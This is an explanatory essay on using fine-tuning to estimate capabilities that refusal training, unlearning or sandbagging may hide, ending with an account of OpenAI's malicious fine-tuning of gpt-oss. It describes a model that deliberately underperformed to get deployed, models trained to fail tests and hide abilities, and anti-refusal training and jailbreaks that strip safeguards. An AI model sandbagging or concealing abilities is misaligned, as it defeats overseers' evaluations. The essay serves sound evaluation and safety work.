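# Fine-tuning a model to estimate capabilities that its training may have hidden

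## What a test of the released model can miss

Capability elicitation means finding out how well an AI model can do a task, which may be better than it does when someone simply asks. Fine-tuning is one of the main methods. An evaluator trains an existing language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) further on a comparatively small amount of data, then repeats the test. Evaluators use the method mostly for dangerous tasks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers often train their models to hold back on these tasks, so a low score on an ordinary test may reflect that training rather than what the model can do.

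Suppose a company publishes a model, and an outside evaluator gives it 200 four-option multiple-choice questions about dangerous viruses. The model answers 58 correctly, or 29%. Random guessing would get about 50 right.

A score of 58 can have several explanations. The most obvious is that the model does not know the subject. It may instead have refused 130 of the questions and got 58 of the other 70 right. It may have once known the material, which its developer afterwards tried to delete. Or it may know nearly all the answers but pick wrong ones, either because its training left it with a tendency to underperform on tests like this or because its developer wanted it to pass as harmless. An evaluator who reads the transcripts will spot outright refusals, but ignorance, deletion and deliberate failure can all look the same there, because each can produce ordinary answers that are wrong about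 seven times in ten.

Scores like this one can support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers have so far mainly argued that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, usually citing capability tests as evidence. These arguments assume that a model is unlikely to do harm with an ability it never showed during testing, a premise Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In the invented case, the premise fails whenever the model has knowledge that the 200 questions did not bring out.

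### What training does to a score

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Training adjusts these weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and train it further.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two stages. During pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text over weeks or months, and the model acquires a broad base of information. This includes whatever the text contained about viruses, unless the developer filtered it out beforehand, which is one way for an ability to be truly absent. Post-training is all the training that follows, including training to follow instructions and to refuse. The released model is what the developer publishes or serves, with all its safety training in place.

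Post-training relies heavily on two methods, and evaluators use both for elicitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example answers, called demonstrations, and adjusts the weights until the model tends to produce answers like them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely. Unlike SFT, RL can be used when nobody can supply good answers, as long as a person or a program can recognise them. But RL can't reinforce good answers if the model never produces any.

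Refusal training uses these methods to make the model decline requests the developer considers harmful. It is not meant to change the model's knowledge, and people regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer anyway.

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. The developer typically uses two sets of text, one on the subject the model should lose and one on ordinary subjects it should keep, and trains the model until its performance drops on the first and holds up on the second. The knowledge may still be in the weights, however. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) could undo the leading methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

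A model is sandbagging when its underperformance on an evaluation conceals what it can do. This can originate with the model or with its developer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics research, then told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without that condition, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the researchers supplied both the motive and the cut-off, the result is evidence that a model can sandbag, but only weak evidence of how often one would. A developer can also train a model to fail the test, in which case the model need not have any goal. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this possibility to Volkswagen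 hiding the high emissions of its cars.

### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

Saying that a model "can" do something is ambiguous here, and Greenblatt and colleagues offer some definitions, which they describe as informal. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the translations.

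A capability is *hidden* from a party when a reasonable prompt would elicit it but that party does not know the prompt. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an auditor but not from the developer. Greenblatt and colleagues create this situation deliberately by training models to perform badly unless the prompt contains a set password.

A model's capabilities can be hidden without any intent to deceive, and even without safety training. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator whose questions happened to sound like such a user's would have recorded a low score and had no reason to suspect that the model could do better.

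The definition of possessing has an acknowledged gap. It captures what someone could get out of a model by prompting, which covers people who reach the model through a company's website or programming interface. It leaves out capabilities that no prompt elicits but a little fine-tuning would. Suppose the model in the invented case has been through unlearning, and no wording of the questions lifts it above 29%, but an afternoon of training does. Under the definition, the model did not possess the capability before that training, yet anyone who can download the weights could do the training themselves. The broader term *suppressed capability* also covers this case, since it means an ability the weights still support but the model does not show when someone asks in the normal way.

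It is hard to say how much training counts as "a little." With enough data and computing power, training can teach a model things it never knew, and the improved score then reflects new knowledge rather than a hidden capability. This distinction matters less for estimating how much harm someone could do with the model, because that person can use the answers whether the training recovered them or added them.

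### Which scores are floors and which are ceilings

Write $M$ for the released model and $S(M)$ for its score. Someone who obtains the model can change it, or the way they use it: rewrite the prompt, connect it to a search engine, train it. Call each such change, or combination of changes, $f$, and let $F$ be the set of all those open to that actor. The worst case for that actor is

$$W_F = \max_{f \in F} S(f(M)).$$

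The actor can always leave the model unchanged, so $W_F$ is at least $S(M)$, and the 29% is a lower bound. If an evaluator tries several changes and keeps the best result, that result is also a lower bound on $W_F$, as long as the actor could have made the same changes. This holds however hard the evaluator worked, because adding options to a set can raise its maximum but never lower it.

To get an upper bound, the evaluator must have tried, for every change the actor could make, one that raises the score at least as much. Che and colleagues appeal to the safety engineering principle that a system should be tested under stresses at least as extreme as those it will meet in use, just as engineers design buildings for several times their intended load. An evaluator who only tests prompts cannot satisfy this principle, even against people who only write prompts. There are far more possible strings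 of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read) than particles in the known universe, and an evaluator tries a few thousand at best.

Three scores make this concrete. All three are invented.

- The released model scores 29%.
- The evaluator fine-tunes it on several hundred demonstrations, and it scores 52%.
- A better-funded laboratory later trains it for weeks with RL, gives it a search tool, and gets 68%.

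For someone who can only type into a chat window, 52% is plausibly an upper limit, assuming the evaluator's training did more than any prompt would. For someone who downloads the weights and has the evaluator's skill and budget, 52% is a rough estimate, but a lucky choice of training data could produce a higher score. For the better-funded laboratory, 52% was only a lower limit, as 68% is for anyone with still more to spend. If a regulator had decided to act at 60%, the evaluator's result would have been reassuring about the chat-window user but badly misleading about the laboratory.

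Some evidence supports the assumption that fine-tuning outdoes prompting. Che and colleagues compared two fine-tuning attacks with five prompt-based ones on 65 models that had been through unlearning. The better fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of them, and on 60 when compared with prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team. This is a good record but not a guarantee, and all 65 models derive from a single small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests a method of editing a model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text). The paper describes tampering with weights or activations as giving "upper-bound estimates". That phrase is fair only if it refers to what someone can get by prompting, since someone who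 tampers more effectively could get more.

Fine-tuning also leaves out improvements that involve no training, such as better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error. A research effort called Project Naptime then gave the model better scaffolding without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. An evaluator who had fine-tuned the model carefully but tested it without good scaffolding might have missed most of that rise. Greenblatt and colleagues, who study fine-tuning to elicit abilities, say it does not help estimate the gains from tools and scaffolds, or from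 very large training runs that teach the model something new.

From cases like this, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, since no principled method exists for telling whether one has elicited the best a model can do. This seems right as a claim about every possible $F$, but too strong for a limited set of actors. They acknowledge, when discussing misuse, that an evaluation could in principle rule out a danger if the evaluators were better than the attackers at finding it. Developers can test versions of the model without safety training and fine-tune in ways an outside user cannot, but this advantage lasts only while the weights stay secret. Once a developer publishes them, or a thief takes them, attackers can do nearly everything the evaluators can. That is why OpenAI, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025),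 fine-tuned its downloadable model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it.

The formula has another problem when the concern is the model's own conduct rather than a human user's. It assumes that the unchanged model performs the same way in the test and in use, but a sandbagging model can perform better in use without anyone modifying it, simply by no longer underperforming.

The bounds apply to test scores, which can differ from the model's actual ability. If the evaluator's training data include the test questions, the score can rise without any gain in ability. If the questions are narrower than the real task, the model may be more useful to an attacker than its score suggests. Both problems can occur without fine-tuning, but leaked questions are a greater risk when the evaluator trains on material close to the test.

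### When the training history is unknown

A developer who sees 29% can look up how the model was trained. If it went through unlearning, an earlier copy of the weights probably exists, and testing that copy would show what the model knew before. An outside evaluator often has only the released model and the developer's description of it. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it becomes harder to elicit capabilities by prompting when laboratories give access only after harmlessness training and unlearning.

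A developer acting in good faith can also suppress a capability by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. A developer may apply a shallow unlearning technique, see the score fall, and sincerely report that the knowledge is gone when the model has only stopped showing it. Or a developer may prepare a version of the model for testing by training away its refusals. If this training targets only explicit refusals, the model may give poor answers instead of refusing. The transcripts would then contain no sign that safety training caused the poor answers.

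Asking the model what it can do does not help. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues formally that a model which draws every distinction a weaker model draws can reproduce the weaker model's replies exactly, so no behavioural test can tell the two apart. A model can therefore falsely deny an ability and pass every behavioural test, whereas testing would expose a false claim to have one. The argument is theoretical, and Mahran acknowledges its limits. It shows that a perfect imitation exists but not that any actual model could work it out, and it assumes that models carry no memory from one question to the next. Still, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that a safety case which argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume the model is cooperating.

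Fine-tuning partly addresses this problem because it changes the weights, so the evaluator is testing a different model. The change may remove whatever produced the imitation, but if it doesn't, a second low score is no more conclusive than the first.

Imperfect imitation can be enough to fool testers. Taylor and colleagues had one team train five models, some of them to underperform, while a second team tried to work out which. Without fine-tuning the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. In a later round, anti-refusal training did not remove the underperformance. So an outside evaluator who assumes a model is refusing, and trains against that, can still get a low score from a model that has the ability. The evaluator needs to try training aimed at the other explanations before treating that score as a sign of inability.

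## Choosing whose use of the model the estimate must cover

Before training against any of these explanations, an evaluator has to decide what the final score should bound. The worst case $W_F$ depends on the set of changes $F$, which depends on who will use the model. The danger may also come from the model itself, without a human adversary. Joshua Clymer separates the two cases in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

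*Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or interacting with it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates the most the model might do by itself in deployment, if something there triggers dangerous behaviour that it did not show in testing.

One of Clymer's examples of a risk measure is the number of backdoors (hidden flaws that let an intruder in) that enter a company's code each month. A malicious employee might use the model to write backdoors, or the model might insert them when nobody asked. The developer can't test either of these directly, so for each it substitutes something at least as dangerous. It replaces the employee with a red team, people whose job is to attack the system. It replaces the model with a version built to behave as badly as the real one plausibly could.

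### Comparing the evaluators with the adversary

Clymer argues that if the model and its surroundings stay fixed, human-bounding elicitation reduces to comparing labour and skill. In his example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone wolves combined, and are probably more skilled individually. If the contractors can't get a dangerous result from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. It makes sense to count all the terrorists because only one of them has to succeed.

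A red team that can stand in for one adversary may be far too weak to stand in for another. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety policy from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers several adversaries: a person or group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree; a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs; and a team backed by a leading state. A hundred contractors might show the most that the first could do with the model, but they would be a poor substitute for the third.

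Attackers may also have more time than evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five evaluators working for a week would put in 25 days of labour, whereas ten attackers working for three months would put in about 650. The evaluators might still do better, through greater skill or deeper access to the model, but they would need to explain which advantage makes up for the difference.

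None of these comparisons is valid if the model holds back only when it detects a test, because the terrorist could then get better answers than the contractors did, with less skill and work.

### When the model itself may hold back

Generalization-bounding elicitation deals with this possibility, which adding staff does not resolve. Suppose the model that scored 29% recognises the virus questions as a test and deliberately picks wrong answers. A hundred contractors could each write a set of prompts and all get low scores. The evaluator's method has to remove the tendency to hold back, and Clymer treats whether it does as an empirical question. He argues that fine-tuning on the specific task can remove it under certain conditions. Skilled people still help, because they write the demonstrations or score the model's attempts, but their skill now has to keep up with the model's rather than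 with a terrorist's.

Besides sandbagging, Clymer lists an aversion to harmful tasks that persists after the model stops refusing them, and a habit of imitating people. For example, if an evaluator asks the model to fool a probe that detects harmful behaviour, the model may respond as a person would to such an odd request instead of working out how to do it.

An evaluation may need both kinds of elicitation. A red team could first find the most effective way of using the model, and the developer could then estimate how much better the model might perform if it stopped holding back. A report that gives only one of these estimates should make clear which one.

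### Why a published model has no fixed adversary

A red team of contractors can stand in for today's terrorists, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, terrorists can also use them in later years. Researchers keep finding better training methods and scaffolding, and anyone who has already downloaded the weights can use these improvements. Clymer doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community."

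He suggests responding by forecasting improvements and monitoring them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor by repeating the evaluation as methods improve, treating a changing situation as a series of fixed ones. The red team can read the same published research as the lone wolves, so it should stay ahead of them. If a new method raises the score past the company's threshold for action, the company can add restrictions or withdraw the model.

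If the developer had published the weights, it could run the same test and get the same score, but it couldn't recall the copies. The evaluation before release therefore has to allow for methods nobody has invented yet, so the developer has to rely on forecasts. GPT-4 Turbo's jump on buffer overflows suggests that these are hard to make.

Keeping the weights private doesn't entirely remove the problem, because attackers may use a new method before the company's next test, and someone may steal the weights. Developers can therefore reasonably count thieves among the adversaries even for a model they never intend to publish, as Anthropic does when it refers to "stolen or modified model weights."

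### What each form of access can expose

An evaluator also needs enough access to imitate the adversary. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and the ability to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives a full view of the internals and lets the evaluator choose the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The level of access determines which explanations of a low score the evaluator can test.

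An evaluator who sees only the model's outputs can spot refusals and try jailbreaks. The developer may also share the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Charnock and colleagues note that this can help distinguish underperformance from a real limit. However, a model can fail without writing down why. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may show that an instruction caused the poor answers. An evaluator who can test only the public product is worse off, because filters can block answers and usage limits can make the sample too small.

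**A helpful-only version** of the model answers requests that the released model refuses, because the developer either left out the refusal training or later reversed it with anti-refusal training. Charnock and colleagues count access to it as black-box, since the evaluator still only sends prompts. If it scores 55% where the released model scored 29%, refusal training is the likely cause of the gap. If it also scores 29%, both versions may have been through unlearning, or both may be sandbagging. Clymer expects helpful-only training to remove a general aversion to harm, because that aversion would show up often during the training. Underperformance on a few important tasks could remain.

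Access to earlier copies of the model, or *checkpoints*, also counts as black-box. The evaluator can use them to test what knowledge the model had before unlearning, but has to try to recover that knowledge from the released weights to find out whether they still hold it.

With **a fine-tuning service**, the evaluator sends training data, the company trains the model on its own servers, and the evaluator tests the result. This can reverse refusals, recover knowledge that unlearning only suppressed, and remove sandbagging if the training reaches it. The service has to accept the evaluator's data unfiltered, because a filter that rejects dangerous material would block the most relevant training. Charnock and colleagues consider this access especially valuable for models that users can modify themselves, either by downloading the weights or through a commercial service such as Microsoft Azure's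 for GPT-4o.

An evaluator with the **full weights** can test the same explanations in more ways. When an attempt through a service fails, nobody knows whether a different training method would have worked. An evaluator with the weights can try one, or edit the activations directly. Charnock and colleagues say that white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations but carries the greatest security risks. They suggest reducing these risks by providing access through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

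Once a model's weights are published, security is no longer a reason to withhold them from evaluators. Outside evaluators may still lack the helpful-only version, the checkpoints and the details of the training data, all of which would make a low score easier to interpret. If the developer withholds these, evaluators have less than they could use, even though the published weights already give attackers most of what they need.

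### What rules and frameworks require

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a way to meet them. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show compliance by other means, and the Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026.

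Appendix 3.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter is the central text on elicitation. Developers who sign the Code must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risks of eliciting too little and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. The appendix gives fine-tuning as one example, alongside prompt engineering, scaffolding, tools, and changes to rate limits and to the computing power available for each answer. Signatories must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the scenario they are assessing. They must also match the model's expected use, for instance by giving it equivalent tools.

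The Code mentions fine-tuning but does not require it in every case. Under its glossary, "including" introduces a required minimum, but Appendix 3.2 introduces its list of techniques with "such as". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' reported practices with the appendix and also treats the list as examples.

Fine-tuning can be hard to avoid when a developer must match what misuse actors could do with the model. If the scenario involves someone who downloads the weights and trains them on biology papers, a developer who only writes prompts has not matched that person. The developer might argue that a helpful-only version is enough to match someone who only wants to remove refusals, but that version would not cover the biology training. If outsiders can only prompt the model, the developer could plausibly match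 them without any training. It would still have to minimise the risk of sandbagging, and prompting alone gives only weak evidence about that risk.

One could also argue that "state-of-the-art" already implies fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues believe that grey-box access, which includes fine-tuning on custom data, corresponds to the Code's "state of the art" standard for evaluator access. Their interpretation concerns access rather than elicitation. A developer that relies on a different state-of-the-art technique has to record its reasons and give them to the EU's AI Office on request.

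The Code is more specific about what evaluators should receive than about the adversary. Evaluators should have access, as appropriate, to activations, gradients and chains of thought, and to the model version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. The Code lists 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times what Claude Sonnet 4.5's external evaluators had. For the theft of weights, its glossary describes a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. Appendix 3.2 gives no such figures for misuse actors, so how strong the elicitation has to be depends largely on the scenario chosen.

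Developers' frameworks tend to state the aim of not underestimating a model's full capabilities without specifying how to achieve it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists this aim among the shared elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, with capability evaluations and their results, but its list of what the reports must contain doesn't name an elicitation method.

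OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company was preparing a new version of that too. The beta edition of the Preparedness Framework noted that fine-tuning may elicit capabilities better. The edition that followed the beta goes further and treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. That edition also lists sandbagging among its "Research Categories", which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes as areas that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking and for which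 the company is still developing threat models and elicitation techniques.

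## Training an open-weight model for the worst case before release

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, two *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, the company tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, because it could not recall the weights afterwards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, is the fullest published account of a developer testing its own model in this way.

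Wallace and colleagues introduce *malicious fine-tuning* (MFT), in which the developer trains a model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field and then tests it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, but Wallace and colleagues argue that a determined attacker would modify the released model. They applied MFT to gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research, but they did not test MFT in that area because gpt-oss was not close to the company's threshold and they did not expect a modest amount of extra training to change that.

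Unlike most outside evaluators, OpenAI knew the model's training history. It had filtered hazardous text, especially on biosecurity, out of the pre-training data and later trained the model to refuse. A low score could therefore come from refusals or from knowledge the model never acquired. The test had no separate step for sandbagging, which can remain after anti-refusal training.

### The assumed adversary

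The attacker in OpenAI's scenario is skilled at machine learning, has good infrastructure for RL, can collect training data in the dangerous field, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's own researchers played the attacker, using the company's most effective RL methods. These researchers are probably more skilled than almost any real attacker of this kind, as Clymer asks a red team to be.

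Money less clearly separates this attacker from one who could start from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. This leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, so the full cost was surely higher. Still, the assumption seems to depend more on expertise than on the computing budget.

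OpenAI asked METR to review the method, but not to consider actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI simulated. METR (2025) gives the example of a biology start-up that, without intending harm, retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own work and publishes the new weights. An attacker who downloaded that model would start from a stronger position than OpenAI's simulated attacker did, so the estimate does not cover this case.

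### Removing the refusals

The first stage was anti-refusal training, in which the researchers ran additional RL that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals of such prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability, as measured by benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If general ability had fallen, a low score on the dangerous tasks could have reflected damage from the training.

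Refusal training had by then been easy to undo for years. In 2023, papers such as *Shadow Alignment*, by Yang and colleagues, found that supervised fine-tuning on a few examples could make a model comply with harmful requests. People have since published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, including several based on DeepSeek's R1, so an attacker may not have to do any training. A company that keeps its weights private can partly protect its model by screening the data customers send for fine-tuning and mixing in examples of safe behaviour. The US telecommunications agency NTIA warned that these measures do not reliably work once the weights are widely available.

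OpenAI used the anti-refusal version as a step towards the final model but also tested it separately, so the results show what each stage added. METR had pressed OpenAI to make this kind of distinction by reporting which failures were refusals and which reflected a lack of ability.

### Biology

For the second stage in biology, the researchers used RL to make the model better at searching the web while it reasoned, and trained it on biology tasks. They then ran four main tests. The first has questions directly about making biological weapons, and the other three use harmless questions that draw on similar skills. The researchers compared the model's results with those of human experts and a helpful-only version of o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time.

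| Test | Task | Expert score | gpt-oss after MFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
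| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

The released model scored 0.0 on the first test because it refused, but after training it outscored the experts. The released model seldom refused on the other three tests, so removing refusals can explain little of any improvement there.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. This suggests that an attacker could get much of the benefit for far less than the assumed budget, since removing refusals costs little and a model can be given a search tool without further training. The researchers' training may still have made gpt-oss use the tool better.

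The model's main weakness was finding errors in laboratory procedures. METR had recommended training on material more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added a set of procedures with deliberate mistakes. It also created TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online, so that the model could not recall the answers or find them by searching the web. The model still fell short of the experts on both tests. These results are better evidence of a real limit than the first low score, because they came after training aimed at the weakness.

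The researchers did not further pre-train gpt-oss on the biology text it was missing. Their closest test was a comparison with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which matched gpt-oss on general benchmarks but had seen about twice as much biology-related text in pre-training. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well on biology. The researchers suggest that attackers may therefore get no quick gains from further pre-training on biology.

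However, the comparison concerns the amount of biology-related text in general, so it does not show what would happen if an attacker trained gpt-oss on the hazardous documents that the filter had removed. The researchers say this might raise the score beyond what RL achieved, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowing facts than on reasoning. This is probably the largest gap in the biology estimate, because an attacker with millions of dollars could try it.

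The claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 also makes the gap sound larger than it was. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual attempts to misuse the model, put it below o3 in reliability and depth.

Sources disagree even on which of the two models scored higher on the tacit-knowledge test. The card puts o3 first, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b was 1.2 percentage points behind. Wallace and colleagues, who tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, found it one point ahead. Some of the tests have confidence intervals several points wide, so none of these differences means much.

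### Why majority voting did not help

An attacker could also spend more computing power on each question, for example by having $k$ copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer. On the tacit-knowledge questions, raising $k$ did not improve the score.

Voting raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others. If the model picks the right option 45% of the time and each wrong option less often, a large enough vote will nearly always be right. But if it picks the right option 30% of the time and a particular wrong one 50% of the time, a large vote will nearly always be wrong, whereas a single attempt had a 30% chance of being right. As $k$ grows, the score approaches the share of questions on which the right option is the model's most likely answer. If the score stays flat, either the model gives much the same answer every time or the gains and losses cancel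 out.

Voting can remove random slips, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Other ways of using computing power might still work. The researchers mention one, having a second model judge several answers and choose the best, but they did not try it in biology. An outside reviewer had recommended this kind of selection for all the evaluations, and OpenAI declined because it expected little further gain.

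### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack requires several steps in sequence. The researchers trained gpt-oss on the easier capture-the-flag challenges, giving it access to a terminal and a web browser, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained solutions so the model couldn't look them up.

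MFT achieved much less in cybersecurity than in biology. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, possibly by chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In the model card, the fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3. On the cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored 0% without help. The models were therefore far from completing these attacks, but the scores cannot show whether fine-tuning helped a little. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, while OpenAI's model card reports none.

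The effect was small partly because the original model never refused these tasks, so anti-refusal training had nothing to recover. Browsing didn't help much either. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and what it found helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its most common failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks of this kind, and the researchers were not surprised that more training on cybersecurity added little.

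They also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions, and software that let gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. Because several methods had little effect, one badly chosen training run is less likely to explain the small effect of the RL.

But the model may be more capable at cybersecurity than its score suggests. Better scaffolding might keep it from wasting time and giving up too soon, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs was basic. They gave the model standard hacking tools but did not try software that splits a job among several agents, which earlier work had found helpful. Better scaffolding alone produced GPT-4 Turbo's jump on buffer overflows. The training challenges also included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

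### What an attacker gains by retrying

Attackers in cybersecurity can often tell whether an attempt has worked, so they can keep trying until one does. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Wallace and colleagues modelled it, as a percentage, with

$$\text{pass@}k = 100 \cdot \left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $\alpha$ describes how far repeated attempts resemble each other. If $\alpha = 1$, the attempts are independent. If $\alpha$ is smaller, a model that has failed once is likely to fail again for the same reason, and each retry is worth less.

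With a hypothetical $p$ of 20%, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. With $\alpha = 0.5$, ten attempts give only a 51% chance, and reaching 89% takes 100 attempts.

The researchers fitted the formula to gpt-oss's results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They call this estimate naive, and it extends well beyond the numbers of attempts they measured. They point out that someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers might be able to make hundreds of attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. The worst case for the same weights therefore differs between these two attackers, even if they have the same skill and budget.

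### From test scores to a release decision

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the Preparedness Framework's High capability level, even after MFT. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could already get, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with open-weight models.

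The first conclusion relies heavily on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and gpt-oss after MFT scored below o3 on most of its tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached High. But o3 was itself near the threshold in biology. According to METR, it had exceeded the expert scores on all of the four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA, so that test could decide whether a model counted as High. One outside reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI refused, saying that dropping it would leave a major gap.

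METR also asked what score would have counted as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them or its reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss usually scored below o3, but not how much higher it could have scored before OpenAI would have changed its conclusion. That margin matters when the score might be an underestimate.

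METR's review had other limits. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved its post before publication. The review still changed the test. In METR's view, OpenAI fully implemented five of its six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which concerned the thresholds.

The second conclusion, about added risk, involves comparing gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get around these models' refusals, but it did not fine-tune them, and it mostly tested them without a browsing tool. It measured added capability as the score of gpt-oss after MFT minus the other model's score as tested. A like-for-like comparison would instead subtract the other model's score after equally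 thorough fine-tuning. That score would be at least as high, so the difference could not be larger. For example, if gpt-oss scored 60 and the other model 57, the measured gap would be three points. If MFT could have raised the other model to 62, gpt-oss would have added nothing on that test.

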